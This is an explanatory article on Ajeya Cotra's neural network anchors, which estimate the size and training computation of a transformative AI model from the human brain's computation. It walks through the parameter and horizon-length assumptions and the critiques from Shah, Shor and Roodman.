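# Neural network anchors: estimating the size of a transformative AI model from the human brain

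## Why the brain is used to estimate the size of a future AI model

The neural network anchors are three estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning an AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra developed them at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation (now called Coefficient Giving) that wanted to know how soon such an AI might arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) assumed that a transformative model would run on roughly as much computation as a human brain, and that it would contain about as many adjustable numbers as neural networks that use that much computation usually do. Cotra then estimated the amount of training data with a formula fitted to existing networks, and used the model's size and the amount of data to calculate how much computation training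 would take.

Cotra's draft also forecast when transformative AI would arrive. That date depends on model size, but also on chip prices, how much companies will spend, and how quickly researchers improve their methods. The accuracy of the size estimate doesn't depend on these other factors.

### Brains and neural networks

A human brain has roughly 1e11 neurons (a 1 followed by eleven zeros, or a hundred billion), cells that signal to one another with brief electrical impulses called spikes. A spike travels down a tail-like fibre that branches and meets other neurons at synapses. When it arrives at a synapse, it can cause the first neuron to release chemicals that make the second more or less likely to fire. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated that the brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and thought it most plausible that a neuron fires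 between once every ten seconds and once a second. Experience alters the synapses, which is one way the brain learns.

An artificial neural network is a large set of arithmetic operations that loosely resembles the brain's network of neurons. Its parameters are numbers adjusted during training, most of which determine how strongly one part of the network influences another. A parameter is a natural counterpart to a synapse, since each governs the strength of a connection, but whether one parameter is equivalent to one synapse is debatable. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, it typically produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

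The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. In the simplest kind of network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so a network with a billion parameters needs about two billion FLOP per pass. Other designs have different ratios of FLOP to parameters, but the ratio tends to stay about the same as a given design grows. This allowed Cotra to estimate a model's parameter count from the computation needed to run it.

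FLOP measure an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s measures the rate at which it is done. If a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, which is about Carlsmith's central guess for what would suffice to match its abilities, then it performs about 1e24 FLOP in its first thirty years. Carlsmith noted that a $10,000 graphics chip of the time could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could in theory match the brain's rate. Nobody in 2020 could make ten such chips do what a person does, so something other than the hardware to run a mind was evidently missing.

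Computation per second is a poor basis for comparing brains and models because a brain works at one speed, while a model's speed depends on its hardware. The same model can run slowly on a single chip or a thousand times faster on a large cluster, using a thousand times as many FLOP/s. Cotra therefore used the subjective second, which is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. Her example, which the research organisation Epoch AI quotes in its summary of the draft, is reading. A person reads about 3 to 4 words of non-technical prose per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process 3 to 4 words. If a model uses a thousand times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, it uses about as much computation per subjective second as the brain does.

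The reading speed is sound. Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or almost 4 a second. But by Cotra's figures, people speak about 2.5 words a second and type little more than one, so the length of a subjective second varies by a factor of up to about four depending on which activity defines it. That variation is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate. The meaning of a subjective second is less clear for work that does not consist of words.

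### Running a model and training it

A new network has random parameters and can do nothing useful. During training, a program runs the network on one example after another, each time comparing the output with the right answer and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats by guessing which animal is in each of a million labelled photographs.

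Training therefore means running the network a great many times. Carlsmith illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, which trained on about 5 million games. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the sort of computer that suffices to run it would take tens to hundreds of years. The size estimate matters so much because size increases training computation in two ways. A bigger network needs more computation on every pass, and it generally needs more examples because it has more parameters to set. If the estimate of model size is off by a factor of ten, the estimate of training computation will be off by a factor of considerably more than ten.

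The best-known earlier forecasts based on the brain counted only the computation needed to run an equivalent machine. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points, and that a vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. That gives a billion instructions per second for the retina. He scaled this up by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing and concluded that home computers would reach this level before 2030.

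Moravec's estimate was less firm than the arithmetic makes it look. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that it had been 1e12 in the 1970s and 1e13 in the mid-1980s, and that the last tenfold rise came from scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and technology writer, used the same method with a larger figure. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that 1e16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the functions of all the brain's regions, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He used this figure rather than the 1e19 calculations per second he thought were needed to simulate every neuron and connection in detail.

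Kurzweil and Moravec both considered software as well as hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by the research group AI Impacts, quotes Kurzweil's statement that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, in time for human-level machines by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never estimated software progress in years, so his argument doesn't show that software would keep up with hardware. Moravec came closer to the modern picture. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot. But he didn't use that factor of 1,000 to calculate his date, which he based on the price of a machine that can run the finished program.

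In an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra argued that the older forecasts had underestimated how much computation it takes to find a program that works something like a brain, even with a computer able to run it. Training is a way of searching for that program, and the computation it uses can be measured.

### What Cotra asked, and why she turned to the brain

According to Epoch AI, Cotra's draft asked in what year an AI project might be able to attain the computation required to train a transformative model. Cotra split this into two questions. The first, which is the only one that involves the brain, is how much computation the training would take with the network designs and algorithms of 2020. The second is when somebody could afford that much computation.

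By a transformative model, Cotra meant a single trained network that would transform the world once many copies of it were at work. She defined "transform" as making the economy grow ten times faster than today, so that the world economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She told Filan that many specialised systems might together do this before any single model could, but the size of a single training run can be estimated.

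Cotra started from what she called a virtual human, a program that could do whatever a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a program would clearly be transformative. It might be more capable than necessary, but probably not vastly more. The human brain is the one known system with these abilities, so its computation is the obvious place to begin the estimate.

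Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computation for the same foundation, uses an analogy to show the limits of this reasoning. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one existing bridge, which is steel. By working out how many bricks could replace the steel, the builder can learn that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the smallest number that would be. Similarly, the brain can indicate an amount of computation that is enough for human abilities, given the right software, but a smaller amount might also be enough. On the other hand, training might not find software as good as the brain's, which is a reason to expect a larger model. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is ten times her figure for the brain, reflecting a judgement about how to weigh these two considerations.

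The main rival method was to plot what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and now, and extend the line. In her interview with Filan, Cotra objected that nobody agrees what the vertical axis should measure. She had heard some people say that AI had automated 0.1 percent of jobs and was a thousand years off, and others say that it had solved vision, hearing and language and only needed to combine them. Computation has a unit, which is a fair reason to prefer it, but the answer was still imprecise. The draft's estimates of the computation needed for training spread over about 22 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 10^22.

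Cotra used the brain to estimate training compute in six ways, and the three neural network anchors carried 65 percent of the weight in her forecast. These three assume the same model size but differ in effective horizon length, which is how much data, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model improved it. The short horizon runs from seconds to minutes, the medium up to days and the long up to years. Cotra gave the short horizon 20 percent, the medium 30 and the long 15. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the short and long figures.) The long horizon got 15 percent because she put the chance that its compute estimate or a lower one would prove sufficient at 80 percent, and had already assigned 65 of those points to the hypotheses with lower estimates. She told Filan that the weighting was the "most subjective and fraught part", but that the median date hardly moved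 when she kept only the neural network anchors and weighted them equally.

The other three were the lifetime anchor (5 percent), the evolution anchor (10 percent), and the genome anchor (10 percent). The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, and the evolution anchor counts the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra reserved the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six anchors were too low.

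Cotra's median date, in the early 2050s, now looks much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander traced most of the error to algorithmic progress, which had cut the computation needed for a given result far faster than Cotra assumed. He also found that a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date on its own as the full mixture. If he is right about the source of the error, the date is poor evidence for or against the size estimate.

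There are four main positions on the size estimate. Cotra thinks the most reasonable central guess is a network that uses about as much computation as the brain, or some ten times more. Some critics think a model will have to be at least as large as the brain, and perhaps far larger, because the brain computes more than the usual figures allow or because evolution produced a better design than engineers do. Others expect much smaller models to be enough, because they think much of the brain's activity is noise, redundancy or the legacy of biological constraints that engineers do not face. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole method. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and infers that a spaceship will have to be as big as the moon.

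## The case for a model that runs on brain-level computation

To estimate model size, Cotra started with about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be less refined than the brain. That gave her a model running on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. She then divided by about 30, her estimate of how many FLOP a network performs per parameter in that time, to get roughly 3e14 parameters. This is about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has, and slightly below her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. Both the ten and the 30 are judgements, and she treated the results as the middles of wide distributions.

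### Why ten times the brain

The starting figure comes from Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving. Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s was the most important number in her model to get right, because every anchor uses it in some way.

Rohin Shah, the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, explains why 1e15 needs adjusting in a summary beneath Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The brain's computation is the same in every decade, so an unadjusted estimate made in 1980 would also have been 1e15 FLOP/s for a transformative model. But programmers in 1980 had much worse methods and would have needed more computation to get the same result. An estimate for 2020 therefore needs a factor to convert between what the brain achieves with a given amount of computation and what can be achieved with 2020 methods.

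One way to guess that factor is to look at other problems that both evolution and engineers have solved. Paul Christiano, one of two technical advisers to Cotra's project, compared a range of human inventions with their natural counterparts. According to Shah, he concluded that the inventions tend to be a hundred to a thousand times less energy-efficient. Cotra gave Filan the example of eyes and cameras. An eye has the equivalent of many more megapixels than a camera, is smaller, and takes far less energy to build. When Filan asked how blind evolution could beat intelligent designers, she answered that a small fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while evolution had billions of years to work on eyes and much else.

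This evidence is indirect because energy efficiency depends mostly on hardware, and a chip that wastes electricity doesn't have to perform more FLOP to complete a task. Cotra needed to know how many FLOP a program requires, and the comparison helps with that only if engineers fall short of nature by a similar margin in most things they design. The result also depends on what is measured. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, as Cotra acknowledged in the interview, but they are far more expensive to make.

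A more direct approach is to compare existing AI models with animals whose brains use a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and large language models use somewhat more. Shah reports that Cotra found it reasonable to call AlphaStar "about as sophisticated" as a bee and GPT-3 "more sophisticated". On that evidence, the networks of 2020 were roughly on a par with animal brains and need no penalty for being less efficient. But the comparison is very loose, because AlphaStar and bees do such different things. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks what the two are supposed to be equally impressive at.

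Cotra also considered that natural selection had an enormous amount of time to improve brains, while human designers can plan ahead and copy what evolution has already found. She thought these advantages roughly cancelled out.

The last consideration reduces the estimate. Evolution shaped the brain for many skills that mattered to our ancestors but don't matter for office work, whereas a transformative model only has to be good at most of the tasks that people now do. Shah gives the example of a virtual personal assistant. Cotra guessed that needing fewer skills reduces the computation required by about a factor of ten. The reduction might be larger for a model that is superhuman at some things and poor at others. Shah lists this possibility among the reasons why transformative AI could come earlier than the draft forecast.

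Cotra summarized the adjustment in her interview with Filan. She multiplied the brain's 1e15 by 100 because human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, then divided by ten because the model needn't be quite as capable as a person, which gives 1e16.

All of the upward adjustment in this version comes from the comparison with natural artifacts. The comparison with animals would give no factor to multiply by, so dividing by ten would leave a model a tenth as large as the brain. Cotra's evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a transformative model should be larger or smaller than the brain. She allowed for this by making the distribution much wider as well as moving its centre.

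The factor of ten also applies only to 2020. Cotra expected designs to keep improving, so her forecast halves the computation needed for training every two to three years, up to a limit. The figure of 1e16 is therefore an estimate for a transformative model built with 2020 methods, and one built in 2040 might be much smaller.

### A closer look at the bee

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked the comparison with bees in detail in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, posted under the name guicost. Shor looked for a task that scientists had given to both bees and neural networks, and chose classifying images after seeing very few examples, because the ability to learn new tasks quickly seemed relevant to having a transformative effect. Arithmetic would have been a bad choice, since people use a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer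 to add two numbers, but this doesn't mean a desktop could replace them.

The figures for bees come from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze, saw a picture, and then chose among four more, one of which marked a feeder with sugar solution. The researchers trained the bees to pick the picture identical to the first one, then tested whether they would pick a different picture of the same kind of thing, such as another landscape or another plant stem. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, even though nobody had trained them to sort pictures by category.

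Shor compared the bees with a small image network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. The network picks the right label out of five 73 percent of the time, and Shor estimated that the bees would have been right about 55 percent of the time with five options. Shor treated the two performances as broadly comparable because the network's pictures were probably somewhat easier to tell apart.

The network needs about 2e7 FLOP to classify an image. Shor estimated the bee's computation with Carlsmith's method, which mostly multiplies the number of synapses by how often they carry spikes and how much arithmetic each spike represents. For a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses, this gave about 4e9 FLOP/s for the third of the brain most involved in vision and learning. At five seconds per decision, the bee uses 2e10 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the network. If the same ratio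 is naively applied to people, a transformative model needs a thousandth of the human brain's computation. Shor estimated this at 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s, a range well below Cotra's central figure of 1e16.

The calculation assumes that a bee decides in five seconds, which is a guess based on visits of up to half a minute. If a bee decides in one second, the gap shrinks to a factor of 200. The larger problem is that Lee and colleagues built their network only to classify images, while a bee uses the same tissue for many other things. Shor thought this was probably the largest source of bias against bees in the comparison. Bees also learned from far fewer examples than networks do, but the comparison leaves this out because it counts only the computation spent on each image.

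In the comments on Shor's post, Shah added that bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and that a bee may make some wrong choices only because it wants to do something else. He thought a transformative model would need less generality than a person, but that this difference would be much smaller than the one between a bee and an image classifier. He therefore reduced the gap by a factor of about 50 and guessed that a transformative model would need a twentieth of the brain's computation, or 5e13 FLOP per subjective second. This is 200 times less than Cotra's estimate. At her 30 FLOP per parameter, the model would have about 1.7e12 parameters.

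Shor read the thousandfold difference between the bee and the network as modest support for the whole approach, because Carlsmith's figures for the brain are themselves uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude and the gap could have been far larger. That is a fair reading, but Cotra had adjusted upwards from the brain, and the most careful version of one of her own comparisons gives a reason to adjust downwards. When Shor put the naive figure into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor recommended a much smaller change, to 2045.

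### From computation to parameters

Cotra could have estimated model size more directly by assuming one parameter per synapse, but she began with computation because it seemed to her more "fundamental" than parameter count and easier to compare across very different kinds of program. Her example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. It was mostly a conventional program, but it set some adjustable numbers, such as how much a safe king is worth, by analysing thousands of master games. Deep Blue's computation reflects how much work it did to choose a move, but the number of these parameters gives almost no idea of it. Other networks have many parameters relative to the computation they do, such as Google's GShard, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each pass.

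Parameters still matter because Cotra's formula for training data depends on them. To convert computation into parameters, she needed to know how many FLOP a model performs per parameter per subjective second. She split this into the FLOP per parameter in one forward pass and the number of forward passes per subjective second.

The number of FLOP per parameter depends on the network's design. It is about two in the simplest kind, the feedforward network, where information moves through the layers once and in one direction. A convolutional network, the usual design for images when Cotra was writing, applies the same small set of parameters to every patch of the picture, so it uses each parameter in many more operations per pass. Cotra put the ratio for typical networks at between 1 and 100. Most networks above that range only process images, and she considered them a worse guide to a transformative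 model than networks that handle language or learn to act.

Cotra assumed that the model runs at human speed and judged that 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be enough. She gave three arguments. A synapse carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, so if parameters are like synapses, the model should use each parameter about that often. If the model mainly works with language and handles one token per pass, it needs a few passes a second to keep up with human speech and reading. If every pass produces an action, the model must match human reaction times, which are about 250 milliseconds for most people and closer to 100 for fighter pilots. That means 4 to 10 passes a second.

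These arguments assume different definitions of a pass. The argument from synapses gives the lowest rates and the one from reaction times the highest, and their ranges don't overlap. Using the whole span from 0.1 to 10 avoided choosing between them. How fast a company actually runs its model is a separate matter. Cotra notes that training on tasks lasting years would require thousands of passes per second to finish in a reasonable time.

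Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. A model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have between 1e13 parameters (1e16 divided by 1,000) and 1e17 (1e16 divided by 0.1). The table works through some combinations for such a model.

| FLOP per parameter per pass | Passes per subjective second | FLOP per parameter per subjective second | Parameters |
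|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1e17 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.25e15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1e15 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 3.3e14 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e13 |

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range from 0.1 to 1,000 is 10. Cotra used about 30 because she expected researchers to raise the ratio of computation to parameters if they could, since a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. Alexander's retelling in Astral Codex Ten uses 10, so he gives the model 1e15 parameters, while Cotra gives it 3e14.

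Cotra's median depends partly on her expectation, because language models of the time did not come near 30 FLOP per parameter per second. GPT-3 performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, the same as a plain feedforward network. If it read four tokens a second, it would perform eight FLOP per parameter per second, as in the second row of the table. At that rate, a GPT-3 scaled up to 1e16 FLOP per second would have about 1.25e15 parameters, four times Cotra's median. To reach 30, it would have to run 15 passes a second, which is faster than any of her three arguments supports. So the median describes a design that reuses its parameters more than GPT-3 does, and Cotra expects such a design based on a guess about what researchers would find worthwhile.

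The ratio is also only a pattern in the networks that people have chosen to build. Cotra says so too, and her own genome anchor departs from that ratio. The anchor keeps the same 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but gives the model only 7.5e8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. That works out to about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second. She told Filan that one could read the anchor as a model with "weirdly few parameters, and weirdly a lot of flops", and she gave it little weight partly because no such models existed.

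The calculation ends close to the number of synapses mostly because it starts from that number. Carlsmith's figure for the brain is largely a count of synapses multiplied by how often they fire and the amount of arithmetic each firing represents. Cotra described the central estimate to Filan as about one FLOP per synapse per second. Taking 1e15 synapses at one FLOP each, multiplying by ten and dividing by 30 gives a third of the number of synapses, and the same would be true for any other starting number. The agreement shows that the adjustments in the two steps nearly cancel, and it isn't independent evidence that a parameter is functionally equivalent to a synapse.

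### Where the width comes from

Cotra's range of 1e13 to 1e17 parameters comes from holding the model's computation fixed at 1e16 and varying only the ratio. The ends of this range are unlikely, since each requires both parts of the ratio to be at their extremes together.

For simplicity, Cotra got her probability distribution for parameters by shifting her distribution for the model's computation down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30. The spread in the parameter estimate therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about computation. Uncertainty about the ratio between the two affects only where the distribution is centred.

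Cotra told Filan that the computation estimate is uncertain because nobody knows the brain's FLOP/s to within a couple of orders of magnitude, or how a transformative model compares with a brain. Shah reports that Cotra added two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation to account for the comparison. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle. A standard deviation of just two orders of magnitude would put that two thirds between 1e14 and 1e18 FLOP per subjective second, and between 3e12 and 3e16 parameters. The full spread is wider because it also includes the uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s.

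Cotra's simplification leaves out the uncertainty about the ratio, but this only slightly understates how uncertain the parameter count is. If every ratio from 0.1 to 1,000 were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation would be about 1.15 orders of magnitude. Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares, so combining this with a standard deviation of 2 gives only about 2.3. Even if the exact ratio were known, the model's size would still have a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 in either direction.

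Even if neuroscientists established that the brain performs exactly 1e15 FLOP/s, the two orders of magnitude of uncertainty that Cotra added for the comparison between brains and models would remain. She was right that the brain's FLOP/s matters a great deal, since changing it moves the whole estimate by the same factor. But much of the uncertainty comes from converting the brain's FLOP/s to a model's, and the evidence for her conversion factor of ten consists of comparisons involving cameras, solar panels and bees.

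### Roodman's objection to the set-up

The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020, a few months before Cotra shared it publicly. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his summary. He mainly objects that Cotra gives weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. Each anchor implies a different amount of training computation, and she averages their distributions. Roodman argues that averaging discards information. If the anchors are all uncertain measurements of the same quantity, the standard method is to multiply the distributions point by point and rescale the result so the probabilities add up to one.

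The two methods can give very different answers. The lifetime anchor has a median of about 1e28 FLOP and the evolution anchor about 1e41, according to Epoch AI. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that both are bell-shaped on a scale of factors of ten and equally uncertain. Averaging them produces two separate humps, one around each median. Multiplying them produces a single hump halfway between, at about 3e34, where neither anchor puts much probability. Roodman acknowledges that this looks strange, and explains that the combined distribution settles on the least unlikely value given both measurements. (In this example it also happens to be the centre of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.)

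He mainly wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, and perhaps merge them, rather than to use a different formula. His own suggestion has two levels of training. The inner level sets a network's parameters, and corresponds to what an animal learns as it grows up. The outer level sets the hyperparameters, the choices that designers make before training starts, such as how many layers a network has. Researchers do this for AI by trying out designs, and evolution does it in nature. Each step of the outer level is one complete run of the inner level, with its huge number of small updates.

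Readers of the post mostly defended Cotra. One replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative AI will look like, not measurements of one quantity. A short-horizon network and a long-horizon network can't both be the first. On this view, it is right to give each hypothesis a probability and average them, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. This fits how Shah describes the weights, as the probability that each path turns out to be the cheapest. The defence seems right about the averaging, but it doesn't address the suggestion of a two-level model, in which the outer search would have to find the size of the network, among other things.

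The dispute doesn't change the estimate of 3e14 parameters, since all three neural network anchors share it. But Roodman's reasoning applies to the factor of ten. Christiano's evidence from artifacts and Cotra's evidence from animals both measure how much more computation the methods of 2020 need than a brain does for the same ability. The artifacts suggest a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the animals suggest about one. If the two were equally reliable, Roodman's method would put the factor between 10 and 30. Dividing that by ten, because the model needn't do everything a person can, gives a model one to three times the size of the brain.

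## How model size becomes training data and training computation

Cotra's figures of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and 3e14 parameters describe a finished model. The computation required to train it also depends on how many subjective seconds of experience it needs. To calculate that number, she estimated how many separate pieces of feedback the model must learn from and how much experience goes into each piece.

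### The training formula

The whole calculation is one product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. K × P^α is the number of data points, each one effective horizon of experience. K and α are constants that describe how data needs grow with model size. If α is 1, a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as much data. At 0.8, Cotra's central value, it needs 74 percent more.

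Suppose a model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second handles a ten-minute phone call and gets one rating at the end. If the whole call counts as one data point, H is 600, and running the model through the call takes 6e18 FLOP. The total training computation is this figure multiplied by the number of calls the model has to learn from.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to run the game or simulated world in which a model might practise. Cotra acknowledges this in a passage quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She expected such environments to need much less computation than the model. The formula also has no separate factor for the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters in each training step. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that the backward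 pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it. A factor of three is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

Because Cotra ties P to F, a model with ten times the F also has ten times the parameters. Each subjective second then takes ten times as much computation, and the number of data points rises by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, so training takes 63 times as much computation. Shah's guess of a twentieth of the brain's computation, which is 1/200 of Cotra's figure, would reduce training computation by a factor of about 14,000.

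The uncertainty grows in the same way, so a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude in F becomes 3.6 orders of magnitude in training computation. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, but on these figures the size of the model adds more, because her weighted mixture of short, medium and long horizons has a standard deviation of only about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

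### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra thought any horizon from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years was plausible, and each of her three anchors covers three orders of magnitude of that range.

| Anchor | H in subjective seconds | In everyday units | Median | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1e3 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | Answering customer service calls |
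| Medium | 1e3 to 1e6 | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | Deciding whether to invest in a company |
| Long | 1e6 to 1e9 | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | Writing a novel, with feedback only on the finished book |

Within each range she treated every factor of ten as equally likely, which is why the medians are so far below the halfway points. Her draft mistakenly gives the start of the long range as 8.8 hours, which is the median of the medium range. If the long range started there, its median would be about 65 days, not the one year she states, so she must have meant 1e6 seconds.

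The customer service example shows why a horizon can be shorter than the task. A company could train a language model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of calls, and finally on ratings of how well it handled calls. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of what the model must learn is how to produce sensible English, and it can get feedback on that at every token. Cotra thought short-horizon models could probably take over or speed up more than 5 percent of the paid work people did in 2020.

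An investment in a company takes longer to judge. Cotra describes part of a venture capitalist's work as a series of roughly independent episodes, each of which involves studying a new company and making a decision. She sees similar episodes, lasting hours or days, in law, medicine and consulting. For long episodes, she imagines a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel before anyone evaluates the result. If the model ran at high speed, those years might take only a few hours of real time.

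Her main argument for long horizons is about learning to learn. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players practise for a few years. GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 subjective years of text. A transformative model would face jobs and research problems that its training data didn't cover, so she thought it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could write such a method by hand, so training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Animals evolved efficient ways of learning, but through selection over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two similar animals learns better, it might take equally long with two similar models.

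Cotra also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. A supervisor who knows which actions pay off later can reward them immediately, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model might also learn a general rule from short problems and apply it to long ones, as with arithmetic. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Its fast tactics were good enough to make up for mediocre strategy.

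The evidence from language models was ambiguous in 2020. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, which suggested that training on short horizons could produce some ability to learn. But Cotra argued that a person could do those tasks in under a minute and would mostly know how from the description alone. She had seen no strong demonstration of a model learning something that takes people more than a few minutes to learn.

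A real task mixes skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed fraction of the training data goes to skills that play out over one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next longer timescale, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if the fraction is 20 percent, but 15 minutes, about 150,000 times shorter, if it is 80 percent. A few very long examples can dominate the total, so the result depends heavily on whether training needs any of them.

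### The central case

With α at 0.8, Cotra's value for K is 1,700. For 3e14 parameters, P^0.8 is about 3.8e11, so the model needs 1,700 times that, or about 6.5e14 data points. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes 6.5e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon length. The table shows this figure multiplied by the median horizon length of each range, next to the published figures for comparison.

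| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the central values | 2e32 | 2e35 | 2e38 |
| Cotra's stated medians | 1e31 | 3e34 | 1e38 |
| Epoch AI's summary | 1e32 | 3e34 | 1e37 |

The two published rows are probably the same numbers rounded differently. Each range of horizons is exactly a thousand times longer than the one before, so the medians should also increase by a factor of a thousand at each step. Cotra's increase by a factor of about 3,000 and Epoch AI's by about 300. Both rows could be rounded from 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37, because 3e31 and 3e37 are each about halfway between powers of ten on a logarithmic scale and can be rounded up or down.

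That series is still about seven times lower than the first row. Cotra's notebook combined whole probability distributions, and the median of the result may not equal the product of the separate medians. K and α in particular can't vary independently, because a law that rises more steeply with model size has to start lower to fit the same existing networks.

Her stated medians imply about 1e14 data points, compared with 6.5e14 in the calculation by hand. A reader's comment on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, which she published in 2022, gives the draft's median as 22 trillion (2.2e13). The highest figure is about 30 times the lowest, but lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 while keeping K fixed would change the estimate by nearly as much.

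The draft also applies the formula to a much smaller model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra assumed a horizon of one hour, because people need hours to learn a new game well. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The result was 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million. She thought nobody had yet built such a model because it would have cost so much and had little commercial value.

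The draft makes a second slip in this calculation by printing 1e11, the model's FLOP per subjective second, where the number of parameters should be. Using 1e11 parameters would give about 4e26 FLOP and a cost of about $4 billion. The stated result, 2.3e25 FLOP, matches a calculation with 3e9 parameters, so the error is only in the printed line.

### Where the exponent came from

The estimate of training data extrapolates from networks far smaller than the one it describes. In 2020 the best evidence came from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the parameters, the data or the computation, and simple formulas fitted the resulting curves.

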